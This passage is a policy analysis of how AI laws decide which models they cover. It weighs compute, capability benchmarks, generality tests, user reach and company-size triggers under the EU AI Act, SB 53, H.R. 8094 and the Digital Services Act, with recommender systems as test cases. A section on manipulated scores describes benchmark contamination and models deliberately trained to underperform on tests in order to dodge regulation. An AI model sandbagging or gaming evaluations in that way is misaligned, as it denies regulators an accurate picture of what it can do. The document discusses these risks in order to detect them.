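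Legislators could make better use of information about a model's teacher by adapting New York's abandoned clause. They could treat a powerful teacher as a reason to examine the student, without adding the teacher's training compute to the student's. A provider whose own training costs passed a modest minimum would name the teachers it knows of, and tests of the student would decide which duties apply. The minimum would have to be lower than New York's $5 million, and the rule would have to cover companies that distil other developers' models. A provider could still escape this check by concealing its teacher, so the regulator would also need a way to apply the rule to strong students based on their test results alone.

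## Capability benchmarks as the trigger

A capability trigger applies a rule to models that reach a stated level on stated tests, usually benchmarks. A regulator could use one to classify a distilled model without knowing its teacher or counting anyone's compute. Legislators use compute and parameter counts as stand-ins for ability, which benchmarks are meant to measure directly. But a benchmark score reflects performance on particular tasks under particular conditions, and it isn't available until the developer has built the model.

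### Three kinds of capability trigger

Legislators can set the level in three ways:

- A fixed-score trigger covers every model that reaches a certain result, such as 60% on a science test.
- A relative trigger covers the models closest to the best ones available at the time.
- A dangerous-ability trigger covers models that can do particular harmful things, such as breaking into computer systems or guiding someone through making a pathogen.

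Suppose a model scores 65% on the science test when the best models score 70%, and two years later the best models score 95%. A fixed-score trigger at 60% covers the model on both dates. A relative trigger for models within ten points of the best covers it only on the earlier date. A dangerous-ability trigger might cover it on both dates or on neither, because a science exam doesn't show whether the model can help with an attack.

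The AI Act's trigger is relative because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. In *AI Act Documents*, the drafters of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice write that they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. This fits a relative trigger, because a fixed score would cover more providers every year. The first condition in H.R. 8094 is a dangerous-ability trigger, but the bill names no tests or scores. None of the laws and bills compared earlier uses a fixed score.

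Capability is formally the main criterion in the EU, and compute only creates a presumption. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a model has systemic risk if suitable tools, "including indicators and benchmarks", show that it has high-impact capabilities. *Recital 111* adds that these benchmarks should strongly predict a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. The European Commission has not yet chosen any benchmarks. Until it does so by delegated act, its guidelines say providers have to notify it only if a model meets a compute-based condition. A provider that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP therefore doesn't have to notify the Commission, even if the model matches the most capable ones and so fits the Act's definition.

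### From four benchmarks to one score

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, asked a pool of 15 outside experts how to apply these definitions. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, recommend combining several benchmarks into one score and comparing it with a reference model's score. The proposal is independent advice, as is the study by Erben and colleagues, which came from the same pool.

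The regulator would begin by choosing benchmarks. Each should be widely accepted and publicly available, and should test general ability or add a skill that the others don't cover. It shouldn't cost more than about $1,000, or take one skilled person more than three days, to set up and run. It also mustn't be saturated, which Hobbhahn and colleagues define as the three best models all being within one percentage point of the maximum. They suggest six:

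- MMLU-Pro, exam questions in many subjects with ten possible answers each;
- GPQA Diamond, science questions that can take an expert more than 30 minutes;
- the hardest of the five levels of MATH;
- HumanEval, short programming tasks;
- 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well a model works as a coding agent;
- a reduced version of MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering.

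To combine the results, the regulator needs a table of scores for many models. Models that do well on one benchmark mostly do well on the others, and a statistical method called principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that best captures this shared variation. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret the sum as general capability. They first rescale each benchmark, so that one with widely spread results doesn't dominate:

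score = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

Here xᵢ is the model's result on benchmark i, mᵢ is the average result of all the models, sᵢ measures how spread out the results are, and pᵢ is the weight from the analysis. Once the regulator has fixed these constants, anyone can calculate a new model's score with simple arithmetic. Hobbhahn and colleagues worked out the constants for the first four benchmarks from the results of 33 models. Their formula multiplies a model's result on GPQA Diamond by 3.27, on MMLU-Pro by 2.60, on MATH level 5 by 2.30 and on HumanEval by 1.98, then adds the four products and subtracts 5.25.

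For illustration, they set the cut-off at the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table applies the formula to GPT-4o and two open-weight models, using their February 2025 results. Each cell gives the model's result and what that result contributes to the score.

| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.735 → 1.91 | 0.763 → 1.98 | 0.732 → 1.90 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.439 → 1.44 | 0.551 → 1.80 | 0.359 → 1.17 |
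| MATH level 5 | 0.476 → 1.09 | 0.662 → 1.52 | 0.452 → 1.04 |
| HumanEval | 0.902 → 1.79 | 0.884 → 1.75 | 0.829 → 1.64 |
| Sum minus 5.25 | 0.98 | 1.80 | 0.50 |
| Score with unrounded weights | 0.99 | 1.83 | 0.52 |

DeepSeek-V3 scores above the benchmark cut-off and Llama 3.1 405B scores below it. But DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and the Llama model about 3.8 × 10²⁵, so the EU, which uses a compute threshold, presumes systemic risk only for the Llama model, the weaker of the two.

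### The cut-off and its revision

Eight of the 33 models score higher than GPT-4o. The weights hardly matter, since a plain average of the four results puts the same eight models above it. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a similar average as a simpler alternative. The choice of reference model matters much more. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave it to the regulator, as a matter of law, policy and risk, but by July 2025 they considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference. If the cut-off were the 2.79 scored by o1-preview, an early version of o1, only one model in the table would be above it, and DeepSeek-V3 would be well below.

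Small differences determine how models near the cut-off are classified. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral AI, scored 0.94 and would have passed GPT-4o if it had scored 1.6 percentage points higher on GPQA Diamond.

To save effort, the proposal tests models in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests, and 19 of the 33 models would have stopped there. The rest take GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5, where the minimum scores are 40% and 45%. Only models that pass this second stage take the other benchmarks and receive a combined score. The percentages are illustrative, and it is unclear whether a model must reach both minimums in the second stage or only one. Llama 3.1 405B scored 35.9% and 45.2%, so it would continue only if one is enough, but its combined score would exclude it in any case.

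Every six months, the regulator would replace saturated benchmarks, update the testing instructions and move the cut-off to keep up with the best models. In practice the cut-off would only rise, so a revision would normally remove models from the upper tier and rarely add an older one.

### How reliable the ranking is

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the ranking by adding random errors, typically of 2.5 percentage points, to the results. This reversed the order of fewer than 2% of all pairs of models. Leaving out any one of the four benchmarks reversed about 4%. They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical use.

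These checks cover small errors, but some in their own table are very large. DeepSeek's R1 scored −2.66, the third lowest of the 33, because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Its result on GPQA Diamond was 7.1%, compared with the 71.5% that DeepSeek reported and the 25% expected from guessing. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, scored below 3% on three benchmarks and 80.5% on the fourth, which suggests a similar fault. The table also lists the old 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 at 73.3% on MATH level 5, slightly above o1-preview. That can't be right, and it may be one of the few values that Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated to fill gaps.

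They describe the table as a proof of concept with known failures, and a regulator would have to be much more careful. Even so, the error for R1 far exceeded the 30% margin the Commission allows for compute estimates and would have excluded one of the strongest open-weight models of the time.

### A test of generality

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, address the lower tier of the AI Act. They ask whether a model is general-purpose at all, not whether it is among the best. Drawing on theories of human intelligence, they list 14 cognitive abilities and reduce them to four domains for testing:

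- attention and search;
- comprehension and expression;
- forming concepts, learning and abstraction;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

Most benchmarks mix several abilities, so Burden and colleagues propose rating each question by how much of each ability it requires. They would then compare a model's performance in each domain with human performance and combine the results into one measure of generality.

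How the regulator combines the results determines whether a strength in one domain can make up for a weakness in another. Suppose one model scores 0.7 in all four domains, while another scores 0.9 in three and 0.1 in the fourth. A threshold on the average score would treat them the same, because both average 0.7.

| Method | Even model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | 0.70 |
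| Geometric mean | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The geometric mean is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together. The harmonic mean is four divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so a single very low score reduces it sharply. For a test of generality, either is better than the arithmetic mean, which gives the two models the same score. The weighted sum in the proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues has the same weakness as the arithmetic mean, because excellent mathematics can compensate for poor general knowledge.

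Burden and colleagues don't recommend a particular mean or threshold. They want the method to stay relevant for about two years, compared with six months between revisions in the other proposal. This is realistic if the regulator sets the threshold against human performance, which doesn't rise whenever a company releases a better model. The trigger would then be a fixed score. The European Commission still uses compute and type of output for the lower tier, but it has said that it may take benchmarks into account later.

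### Recommenders

A recommender that predicts clicks can't answer exam questions or write programs, so it has no score on any of these benchmarks. An official who entered zeros in the formula would get −5.25, lower than the score of any of the 33 models. If the rule is about weapons knowledge, the recommender should fall outside it, however many rows its embedding tables have. A statute should still specify that a model unable to take the tests is outside the trigger, since a missing result could also mean that the provider never ran them.

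If the rule is about what people see online, a language benchmark wrongly misses every classical recommender. A regulator could use a test of click prediction instead. The 26-billion-parameter and 5-million-parameter versions of the MLPerf recommender reached the same target on such a test, so the trigger would at least treat them alike. But accuracy in predicting clicks is a poor measure of influence, because an average recommender on a website with 45 million users affects more people than an excellent one in a small online shop.

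### Mixture-of-experts models

Regulators who use a benchmark score don't have to choose between a mixture-of-experts model's total and active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 gets the same score whether they count its 671 billion total parameters or its 37 billion active ones. Scores also reflect what idle experts contribute, which compute doesn't. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a threshold of 55% on MMLU would separate the dense model from the mixture-of-experts model, but no compute threshold could.

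Small dense models can do well too. In the February 2025 results, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored higher (−0.17) than Meta's older Llama 3 with 70 billion (−0.33), although by the rule of six it used only about an eighth of the training compute. The Qwen team's August 2026 results for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next show the same for a sparse model.

### Distilled models

Distilled models are the strongest case for a capability trigger, because regulators can apply one without deciding how much of the teacher's compute to count. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored 62.1% on GPQA Diamond in the company's own tests. Only two of the 33 models scored higher in February 2025, though the testing conditions differed.

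However, distillation passes on some abilities much better than others, so the result depends on which tests the regulator chooses and in what order. Suppose a student model that learned mainly from worked solutions scores 60% on MMLU-Pro, 50% on GPQA Diamond, 90% on MATH level 5 and 80% on HumanEval. Its combined score would be 1.60, well above GPT-4o's. But under the staged procedure the regulator would never calculate that score, because 60% on MMLU-Pro is below the first minimum. A regulator could avoid this by also moving a model to the final stage if it scores very high on any one benchmark.

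The formula could also overstate a student's general ability. A student might match its teacher on mathematics and programming, which make up two of the four benchmarks, but fall far short in languages, law or long conversations. More varied tests would help, as would a harmonic mean.

A trigger based on dangerous abilities needs tests of those specific abilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that coding benchmarks would be useless for assessing biological abilities. A student model trained only on mathematics might pass the general cut-off but answer questions about pathogens poorly, while a model with weaker general abilities but specialised training could answer them well.

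### Timing and forecasts

Duties that apply during training, such as securing the model against theft, can't wait for benchmark results.

Forecasts partly answer this objection. A provider that disputes the presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP may submit benchmark results predicted from smaller training runs. But Hobbhahn and colleagues say predicting capabilities from such trends is "still elusive", so a forecast is better suited to supporting an argument than to triggering duties. The delay also matters less for models below the compute threshold, because the Commission would mostly be deciding about models already on the market, which it can test.

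### Prompts, tools and tokens

A model's score can vary widely with its instructions, tools and token limit, as the failed test of R1 shows. Providers also decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these decisions, as Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*.

Hobbhahn and colleagues respond with a standard procedure. On the question-and-answer tests, the model would reason step by step without seeing worked examples, and testers would average three runs of each test except MMLU-Pro. On the agent tests, the model would have a command line, Python and a code-editing tool. The regulator could supply all of this in Inspect, open-source testing software from the British government. However, the procedure doesn't set a token limit, which was the setting that distorted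 R1's result.

A relative trigger only needs to rank models under equal conditions, so a standard procedure is enough. For a dangerous-ability trigger, the regulator has to find out the most a model can do. A model that fails under standard conditions may still be dangerous, because a determined user will try many prompts, add tools and pay for more tokens.

### Saturation

A model that answers everything correctly gets the maximum combined score of 4.90. Two such models would get the same score even if one were far more capable. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 97.0% on HumanEval and 95.2% on MATH level 5 in February 2025, so these benchmarks are unlikely to separate the leading models of late 2026.

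The six-monthly revision is meant to solve this problem, but it may be too fast for EU procedure. Under Article 51, the Commission adds benchmarks by delegated act, which the Parliament or the Council can delay for up to six months. In the worst case, new benchmarks would take effect just as the next revision was due. The Commission could perhaps avoid this by putting only the method into the delegated act and updating the list of benchmarks separately. Each new benchmark would also require retesting the reference model and every model near the cut-off.

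### Scores that change without ability

Developers can raise a model's score without improving the model by training it on the test questions. This sometimes happens by accident, because public questions end up in training data. Developers can also lower the score by training the model to do badly or by testing it carelessly. Heim and Koessler therefore rate capability tests as easier to manipulate than compute.

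Hobbhahn and colleagues would ban training on the test questions and rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to detect it. They also expect companies to avoid low scores because these make a product look weak to customers. This argument is persuasive for a company that competes on published results, but less so for one that sells a specialised product or uses its model internally. If the regulator gets a substantially better result using the provider's stated method, the regulator's result would count.

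Secret test questions would make cheating harder, but they would also prevent providers from assessing their own models. Combining public benchmarks for self-assessment with secret ones for checks seems best.

The Commission has had the power to run its own evaluations since August 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times report that the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, has only about 40 people in its safety unit. Running six benchmarks on each of the roughly 65 models that may now exceed 10²⁵ FLOP would take 1,170 working days at the proposal's limit of three days per benchmark, or about five people for a year. Repeating the tests every six months would take ten people. These are upper estimates, because testers would need to set up each benchmark only once, so the AI Office has enough staff for at least spot checks.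 Thorough tests for dangerous abilities would take much more work.

### Compute and scores as checks on each other

Compute works well as a first filter because it is available early, and benchmark scores can correct it later in both directions. Llama 3.1 405B exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP but scored below the illustrative cut-off. A provider could use that kind of evidence to dispute the presumption, although the European Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3 and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 (about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of six) scored above the cut-off but were below 10²⁵ FLOP, so only designation could put them in the upper tier.

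A large mismatch between a model's score and its training compute can also reveal an error. DeepSeek made R1 by further training the base version of DeepSeek-V3, so a score 4.5 points lower than DeepSeek-V3's should lead an official to look for a faulty test or deliberate underperformance. A surprisingly high score for a model's compute could come from an efficient design, a strong teacher model, leaked test questions or an incorrect compute count, and the official would have to investigate to find out which.

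Compute figures can be used to check benchmark scores only if the two are independent. Epoch AI's estimates of compute from benchmark scores, for example, can't be used to check those same scores.

### Designation on capability grounds

The European Commission writes in its answers about AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when it considers designation. The scientific panel that can alert the Commission to candidates first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

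As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have confirmed designating any model below 10²⁵ FLOP on capability grounds. *Article 52* requires it to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets, so any designation should eventually become public. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no model qualifies, because the Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August and had postponed work on the criteria. Until the Commission names benchmarks and a reference model, a provider below the compute threshold can't tell from its own scores whether its model counts as one of the most advanced.

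## Tests of generality, reach and company size

Most rules apply their parameter, compute or benchmark thresholds only to models that can do many kinds of task, and some also depend on how many people use a model or how much its developer earns. These conditions exclude classical recommenders from the AI rules compared so far. They matter more for newer recommenders, because some use as much training compute as a large language model.

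### Three definitions of a general model

The AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, while California's SB 53 and the U.S. House bill H.R. 8094 cover foundation models. California's definition has only three conditions, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA, a public database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). The other two definitions are longer.

| | AI Act, Article 3(63) | SB 53 | H.R. 8094 |
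|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A large amount, as a typical case | A broad data set | Broad data |
| Self-supervision | Typical case | Not mentioned | "Generally" |
| Parameters | None in the article; a billion in recital 98 | None | "Generally" at least a billion |
| Generality | The model displays significant generality | Designed for generality of output | Designed for generality of output |
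| Tasks | Competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks | Adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks | Applicable in many contexts, adaptable to many tasks, or able to issue many outputs |
| Use in other products | Other companies can build it into a variety of systems | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Left out | Models in research or prototyping before release | Nothing further | Fully open-source models, by a separate exemption |

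The European definition depends on what a model can do, while the American ones depend partly on what its developer designed it for. If a company trains a model only to translate, but it also writes programs and drafts contracts well, the model meets the European definition. In California, the company could argue that it never designed the model for general output. If a developer designs a chatbot for all kinds of tasks but it performs none of them competently, the chatbot doesn't meet the European definition, but the developer couldn't make the same argument in California.

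H.R. 8094 has the loosest wording on tasks, because a model needs only one of the three properties in the table. A recommender that can return any of a billion videos arguably produces a wide range of outputs. But the bill also requires that the developer designed the model for generality, which probably excludes the recommender, since every output is a video to watch next.

### The European Commission's output condition

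Terms like "significant generality" are hard to apply, so the European Commission pairs its figure of 10²³ FLOP with a condition that is easier to check. The model must generate language, or generate images or video from text. Speech counts as language, and computer code counts as text. The Commission argues that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. It considers image and video generators narrower, but flexible enough to include.

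The guidelines apply the condition to several hypothetical models, each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP for a single purpose:

| Purpose of the model | Meets the output condition | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Playing chess or video games | No | No |
| Modelling weather or physical systems | No | No |
| Transcribing speech | Yes | No |
| Reading text aloud | Yes | No |
| Sharpening or repairing images | Yes | No |
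| Composing songs from prompts and lyrics | Yes | No |

The output condition alone indicates that the chess and weather models are out of scope. The other four models meet it and are out of scope only because they can't do anything else competently. An official therefore still has to judge generality whenever a narrow model produces words or pictures.

The Commission also applies its own wording loosely. The condition mentions generating images from text, but the guidelines treat a model that sharpens existing photographs as meeting it.

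The condition can exclude models that matter for a rule about weapons. A model that designs proteins or DNA sequences doesn't generate language, so the condition suggests it is not general-purpose, even if it could help someone make a pathogen. Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of output the Commission should consider, but the Commission can designate only models that are already general-purpose. A specialised biological model would have to show unusual generality before that factor could affect its classification.

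### Recommenders with the compute of a language model

Training compute used to separate recommenders from language models without any help from the output condition. That changed when Meta redesigned its recommenders to resemble language models. The design, which Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, call a generative recommender, works as follows:

1. The model receives a user's history as one long sequence in which items and actions alternate, such as a video, "watched to the end", another video, "skipped".
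2. At each item, it predicts what the user did next, using everything earlier in the sequence.
3. Training compares all these predictions with the actions the user actually took, so one pass through a long history provides many training examples.

A classical recommender processes each of those examples separately. By sharing the work, Meta could run a model that performs 285 times as many operations as its predecessor. The older design stopped improving at around 200 billion parameters, while the new one kept improving up to 1.5 trillion. In an online test, the new design raised Meta's main measure of user engagement by 12.4%.

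Zhai and colleagues report that a year of training for their largest model took nearly as much compute as GPT-3 and Llama 2. Their July 2024 slides specify the versions with 175 billion and 70 billion parameters. By the rule of six, GPT-3 took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP and Llama 2 about 8.4 × 10²³. These figures differ by a factor of almost three, so the comparison is loose, but both are well above 10²³.

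The figure covers one year because Meta trains the recommender continuously on new user activity. Under the European Commission's lifecycle rule, this later training counts towards the same model, so the total would rise every year while the model did the same job. At a constant rate, it would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after 12 to 32 years. Data would not limit this training, since recommendation systems generate an estimated 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens a day, according to the slides, while Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in all.

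Meta's advertising recommender GEM may be larger. In an August 2026 engineering post, Meta says GEM has trillions of embedding parameters and billions of others, and trains "at LLM scale" on several thousand of the latest chips. Its training compute grew fourfold in 12 months, and the chips now achieve 20 to 25% of their peak speed. These figures aren't enough to calculate its total training compute.

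Both systems pass tests that excluded classical recommenders. The generative recommender has far more than a billion parameters and trains on a huge amount of data. Its training is also arguably self-supervised, because the correct answers are the next actions in the sequence, which nobody has to label. Under Recital 98, a model with these features should count as general, so a literal reading would classify a model that ranks posts and videos as a general-purpose AI model.

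That reading is almost certainly wrong, because recitals aren't binding and the article requires a wide range of distinct tasks. The recommender also fails the output condition, because it predicts actions and doesn't generate language. The Commission's chess model likewise uses plenty of compute without qualifying as general-purpose. Article 51's presumption covers only general-purpose models, so it wouldn't apply to the recommender even above 10²⁵ FLOP.

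Meta calls GEM a "foundation model" for advertising, but the label has no legal effect. GEM's status in California and under H.R. 8094 would depend on whether records of what billions of people clicked count as "broad" data. The records are vast but all of one kind, and Meta designed the model to predict responses to advertisements. Excluding GEM makes sense if a rule is meant to address weapons knowledge, but not if it is meant to address influence on users.

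### Recommenders that can write

The output condition is harder to apply when a company builds its recommender from a language model. Google did this for YouTube with a system that He, Heldt and colleagues (2025), in *PLUM*, describe. They began with small versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 language model and adapted them in stages:

1. Each video gets a short series of codes based on its content, so that similar videos have similar codes. The codes become new words in the model's vocabulary.
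2. The model continues its training on 260 billion tokens, half of them from watch histories and half from text about videos, such as titles and transcripts. It learns what the codes mean but can still write ordinary text.
3. Google trains it further to respond to a user's history with the codes of the next video the user will click.

The main version has about 4.2 billion parameters, of which 900 million are active. YouTube uses it to select candidates for long videos and Shorts. The model's neural network holds 90% of its parameters, compared with 0.4% in the older system it was tested against, where embedding tables held almost all the rest.

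The second stage took 10²² FLOP, but Google then trains the model on about 250 million new examples a day. If each is 1,536 tokens long, as in the study's scaling experiments, the rule of six gives about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP a day. The total would pass 10²³ FLOP in about six weeks, not counting the original training of Gemini.

*GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a different system, built from an open-source language model. Software turns a Netflix member's viewing history into a written description, and the model processes this text once to score every title in the catalogue. The model is trained mainly to rank titles and predict text, but in use it only ranks. Netflix tested it on about 10% of its traffic for four weeks. The company's main measure improved by 0.006%, a tiny but statistically significant gain over a system that engineers had refined for years.

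There is a good argument that both are general-purpose AI models. The Commission's condition is about what a model *can* generate, and Li and colleagues preserve their model's ability to write, partly so that it could one day explain its recommendations. The AI Act's definition applies however a company puts the model on the market. A model that never leaves the company's servers is still covered, because recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a service it offers.

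Google made its video recommender from Gemini, its own general-purpose language model, so under the lifecycle rule the recommender could share the classification of the Gemini version it came from. Netflix started with another developer's model, so the Commission's one-third test for modified models would apply instead.

The argument for excluding these recommenders is that a model that can produce sentences isn't general-purpose unless it does many tasks well, as the speech-transcription example shows. He et al. show the model writing after the second stage, but before Google trains it to answer with video codes, and such specialised training often damages other abilities. American definitions favour exclusion more clearly, because both companies designed the final model to recommend things.

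Evidence about what language training contributes to recommendations also supports exclusion. He et al. trained one version of a recommender from Gemini and another from random starting values, then put both through the same later training stages. The correct video was among the first ten suggestions 28% of the time for the version based on Gemini and 27% for the other, but the version without Gemini struggled to write a coherent phrase. Two recommenders of nearly equal quality could therefore differ in whether they meet the output condition. *Architecture is All You Need* (2025) reports that a recommender with the structure of a language model, but with tokens for items instead of text, outperformed recommenders based on trained language models at a small fraction of their size.

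An official could settle a particular case by testing the final weights on general tasks, such as those in the four domains that Burden and colleagues propose. GenRec might pass because its training continues to include language, while YouTube's production model seems more likely to fail. However, the lifecycle rule could still cover a narrow final version if it was developed from a more general model.

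Including either system in a rule about weapons knowledge would achieve little at present. People using YouTube or Netflix give the recommender their viewing history and cannot ask it about chemistry. This would change if the company added a text box that passed requests to the model, or if someone stole the weights. Li and colleagues already see steering recommendations through written prompts as an advantage of their design.

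### What the Digital Services Act requires of recommenders

The EU regulates recommenders, regardless of their size, through the Digital Services Act of 2022. The act applies to online platforms, which store content from their users and show it to the public. All but the smallest platforms must explain in their terms of service the main criteria behind their recommendations and how users can change them.

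Much heavier duties begin at 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Platforms publish their user numbers every six months, and the European Commission designates those above the threshold. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram are among them. A designated platform must:

- assess at least once a year how its service could spread illegal content or harm fundamental rights, elections, public health and children, taking the design of its recommenders into account;
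- reduce the risks it finds, if necessary by changing a recommender;
- offer users at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling them;
- pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to data.

The Commission can require a platform to explain how its algorithms work and can fine it up to 6% of worldwide turnover. A platform must also assess the risks before it introduces a feature likely to seriously affect them. These duties stay the same when YouTube replaces a recommender full of embedding tables with one based on Gemini, however much the parameter count changes.

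Under recital 118 of the AI Act, a model built into a designated platform is subject to the Digital Services Act's risk rules, and the corresponding AI Act duties count as fulfilled unless significant risks emerge that those rules don't cover. If the Gemini-based recommender turned out to be a general-purpose model with systemic risk, Google would not have to assess its effect on elections separately under each law.

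The platform law also has gaps. Netflix selects and licenses its catalogue and doesn't host videos from users, so it isn't an online platform, although it has hundreds of millions of members worldwide. A recommender on a platform with 40 million EU users isn't subject to the risk assessment, even if it works exactly like YouTube's. Companies can also dispute their user numbers. The fashion retailer Zalando argued that only about 30 million of its 83 million monthly users saw content from other sellers. The EU's General Court rejected the argument in September 2025 because Zalando couldn't show which users those were.

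### User and download numbers in AI rules

Some AI rules also measure reach, but they count different things:

| Rule | What it counts | Number | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Monthly users of a service in the EU | 45 million | Heaviest platform duties |
| H.R. 8094 | Monthly users of a model | More than 10 million | Company covered |
| H.R. 8094 | Monthly downloads of a model | More than 10 million | Company covered |
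| AI Act, Annex XIII | Registered business users in the EU | 10,000 | Presumption of high reach, one factor among several |

The U.S. House of Representatives bill counts people who use the model through another company's product. Suppose a developer's own chatbot has six million monthly users, and a travel website with five million users runs on the same model. If no one uses both, the model has 11 million users and meets the condition, though neither service would meet it alone. Counting this way suits a rule about faults in a model, because those faults affect every product built on it. It also makes users harder to count, because the developer may not know how many customers the travel website has or how many of them also use the chatbot.

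Downloads are a weaker measure of reach. One company can download a model once and serve millions of people, while automated software can download it thousands of times without adding a user. The bill also exempts fully open-source models, so its download condition would mainly affect models that have available weights but aren't fully open because of their licence or missing training data.

Reach is a good measure of harms that grow with an audience. A slight bias in a recommender could matter far more in the feed of 100 million voters than on a hobby forum. Reach is a poor measure of the catastrophic risks in SB 53, because one person with the right instructions could be enough to cause the harm. Regulators also learn a model's reach only after release, when a dangerous model may already have spread. H.R. 8094 partly avoids these problems by making reach an alternative to compute and risky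 capabilities, so low reach never excludes a model.

The bill's user condition applies only to foundation models. Facebook's recommenders have far more than 10 million users, so whether the bill covers them depends only on whether they are general enough to count as foundation models. The Digital Services Act has no generality requirement because its drafters wanted to regulate the effects of a service, whatever software produces them.

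### Regulating the company

A threshold could also measure the size of the developer. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to companies that spend large amounts on it, instead of to particular models. Its sample trigger is $1 billion in research and development, either spent in the previous calendar year or planned for the current one. Only spending on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks counts. The paper describes the wording and the amount as illustrative.

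They argue that some important risks don't belong to any one model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or employ someone who sabotages its safety tests. It might run hundreds of small models that together are more dangerous than one large model. Rules for companies could require better security and management in all these cases. American law already regulates banks and insurers at the company level, because their products change faster than the firms do.

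A company trigger also avoids the need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Under a model-based rule, a developer that updates its chatbot every week has to know which updates require a new report. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report on all its models at regular intervals, and also whenever it makes a decision likely to increase capability or risk substantially. That would work well for recommenders and language models that are trained continuously. Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to triggers based on dangerous abilities, because a company could avoid the rule by not looking for those abilities.

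SB 53 uses a compute threshold for models and a revenue condition for the heavier duties. In AGORA's text, a frontier developer counts as large if its group's gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue from any source counts, including advertising and cloud storage.

Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model, such as its languages, intended uses and restrictions, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their assessments of that risk and disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

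Tests based on revenue and research spending can classify the same company differently. A start-up that raises $3 billion from investors and spends half of it on a new model meets Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, even if it has no customers. California would not classify it as a large frontier developer until its revenue exceeded $500 million. Research spending indicates how close a company is to the leading edge of research. Revenue indicates whether it can afford to comply, but investors' money can pay for compliance too, which is an argument for counting spending.

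However, spending is also hard to measure. Meta had to develop new software for attention and low-precision arithmetic to train GEM efficiently. If it also uses the same engineers or data centres for its language models, it has to decide what share of the cost is for general-purpose research. Revenue is easier to verify because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors.

### A small developer and a large recommender company

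Two hypothetical companies show how these triggers work. The small one has 30 employees, $20 million in revenue and $40 million in annual research spending. It used distillation and a sparse design to build a language model that nearly matches the best ones, with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. The large one has $80 billion in revenue, and its short-video platform has 200 million monthly users in the EU. It spends $6 billion a year on AI research, all of it on a recommender that can't write text and uses 5 × 10²³ FLOP a year.

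| Rule | Small company's language model | Large company's recommender |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, basic duties | Covered | Not covered |
| AI Act, systemic-risk duties | In practice, only if the Commission designates it | Not covered |
| SB 53 | Not covered | Not covered |
| H.R. 8094 | Covered if it does well at risky tasks | Not covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | Not covered | Not covered |
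| Digital Services Act | Not covered | Heaviest duties |

If the purpose is to limit weapons knowledge, SB 53 and the spending trigger wrongly miss the small company. Removing California's revenue condition wouldn't help, because the condition matters only above the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the company's model is far below it. By Heim and Koessler's estimate, adjusted for falling prices, compute at that threshold now costs about $35 million. A company with little revenue could therefore become a frontier developer and still have only the lighter duties. If a corporation with $600 million in revenue then bought the company, the heavier duties would apply, though the model would be the same.

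Defenders of these limits reply that small companies can't afford large compliance departments, and that regulators have few experts and should focus them on the leading developers. California's legislature accepted this reasoning, but the law's text in AGORA includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need another law. Whether it already needs one depends on how quickly small developers can match the dangerous abilities of frontier models. The results for distilled and sparse models suggest that the delay may be short.

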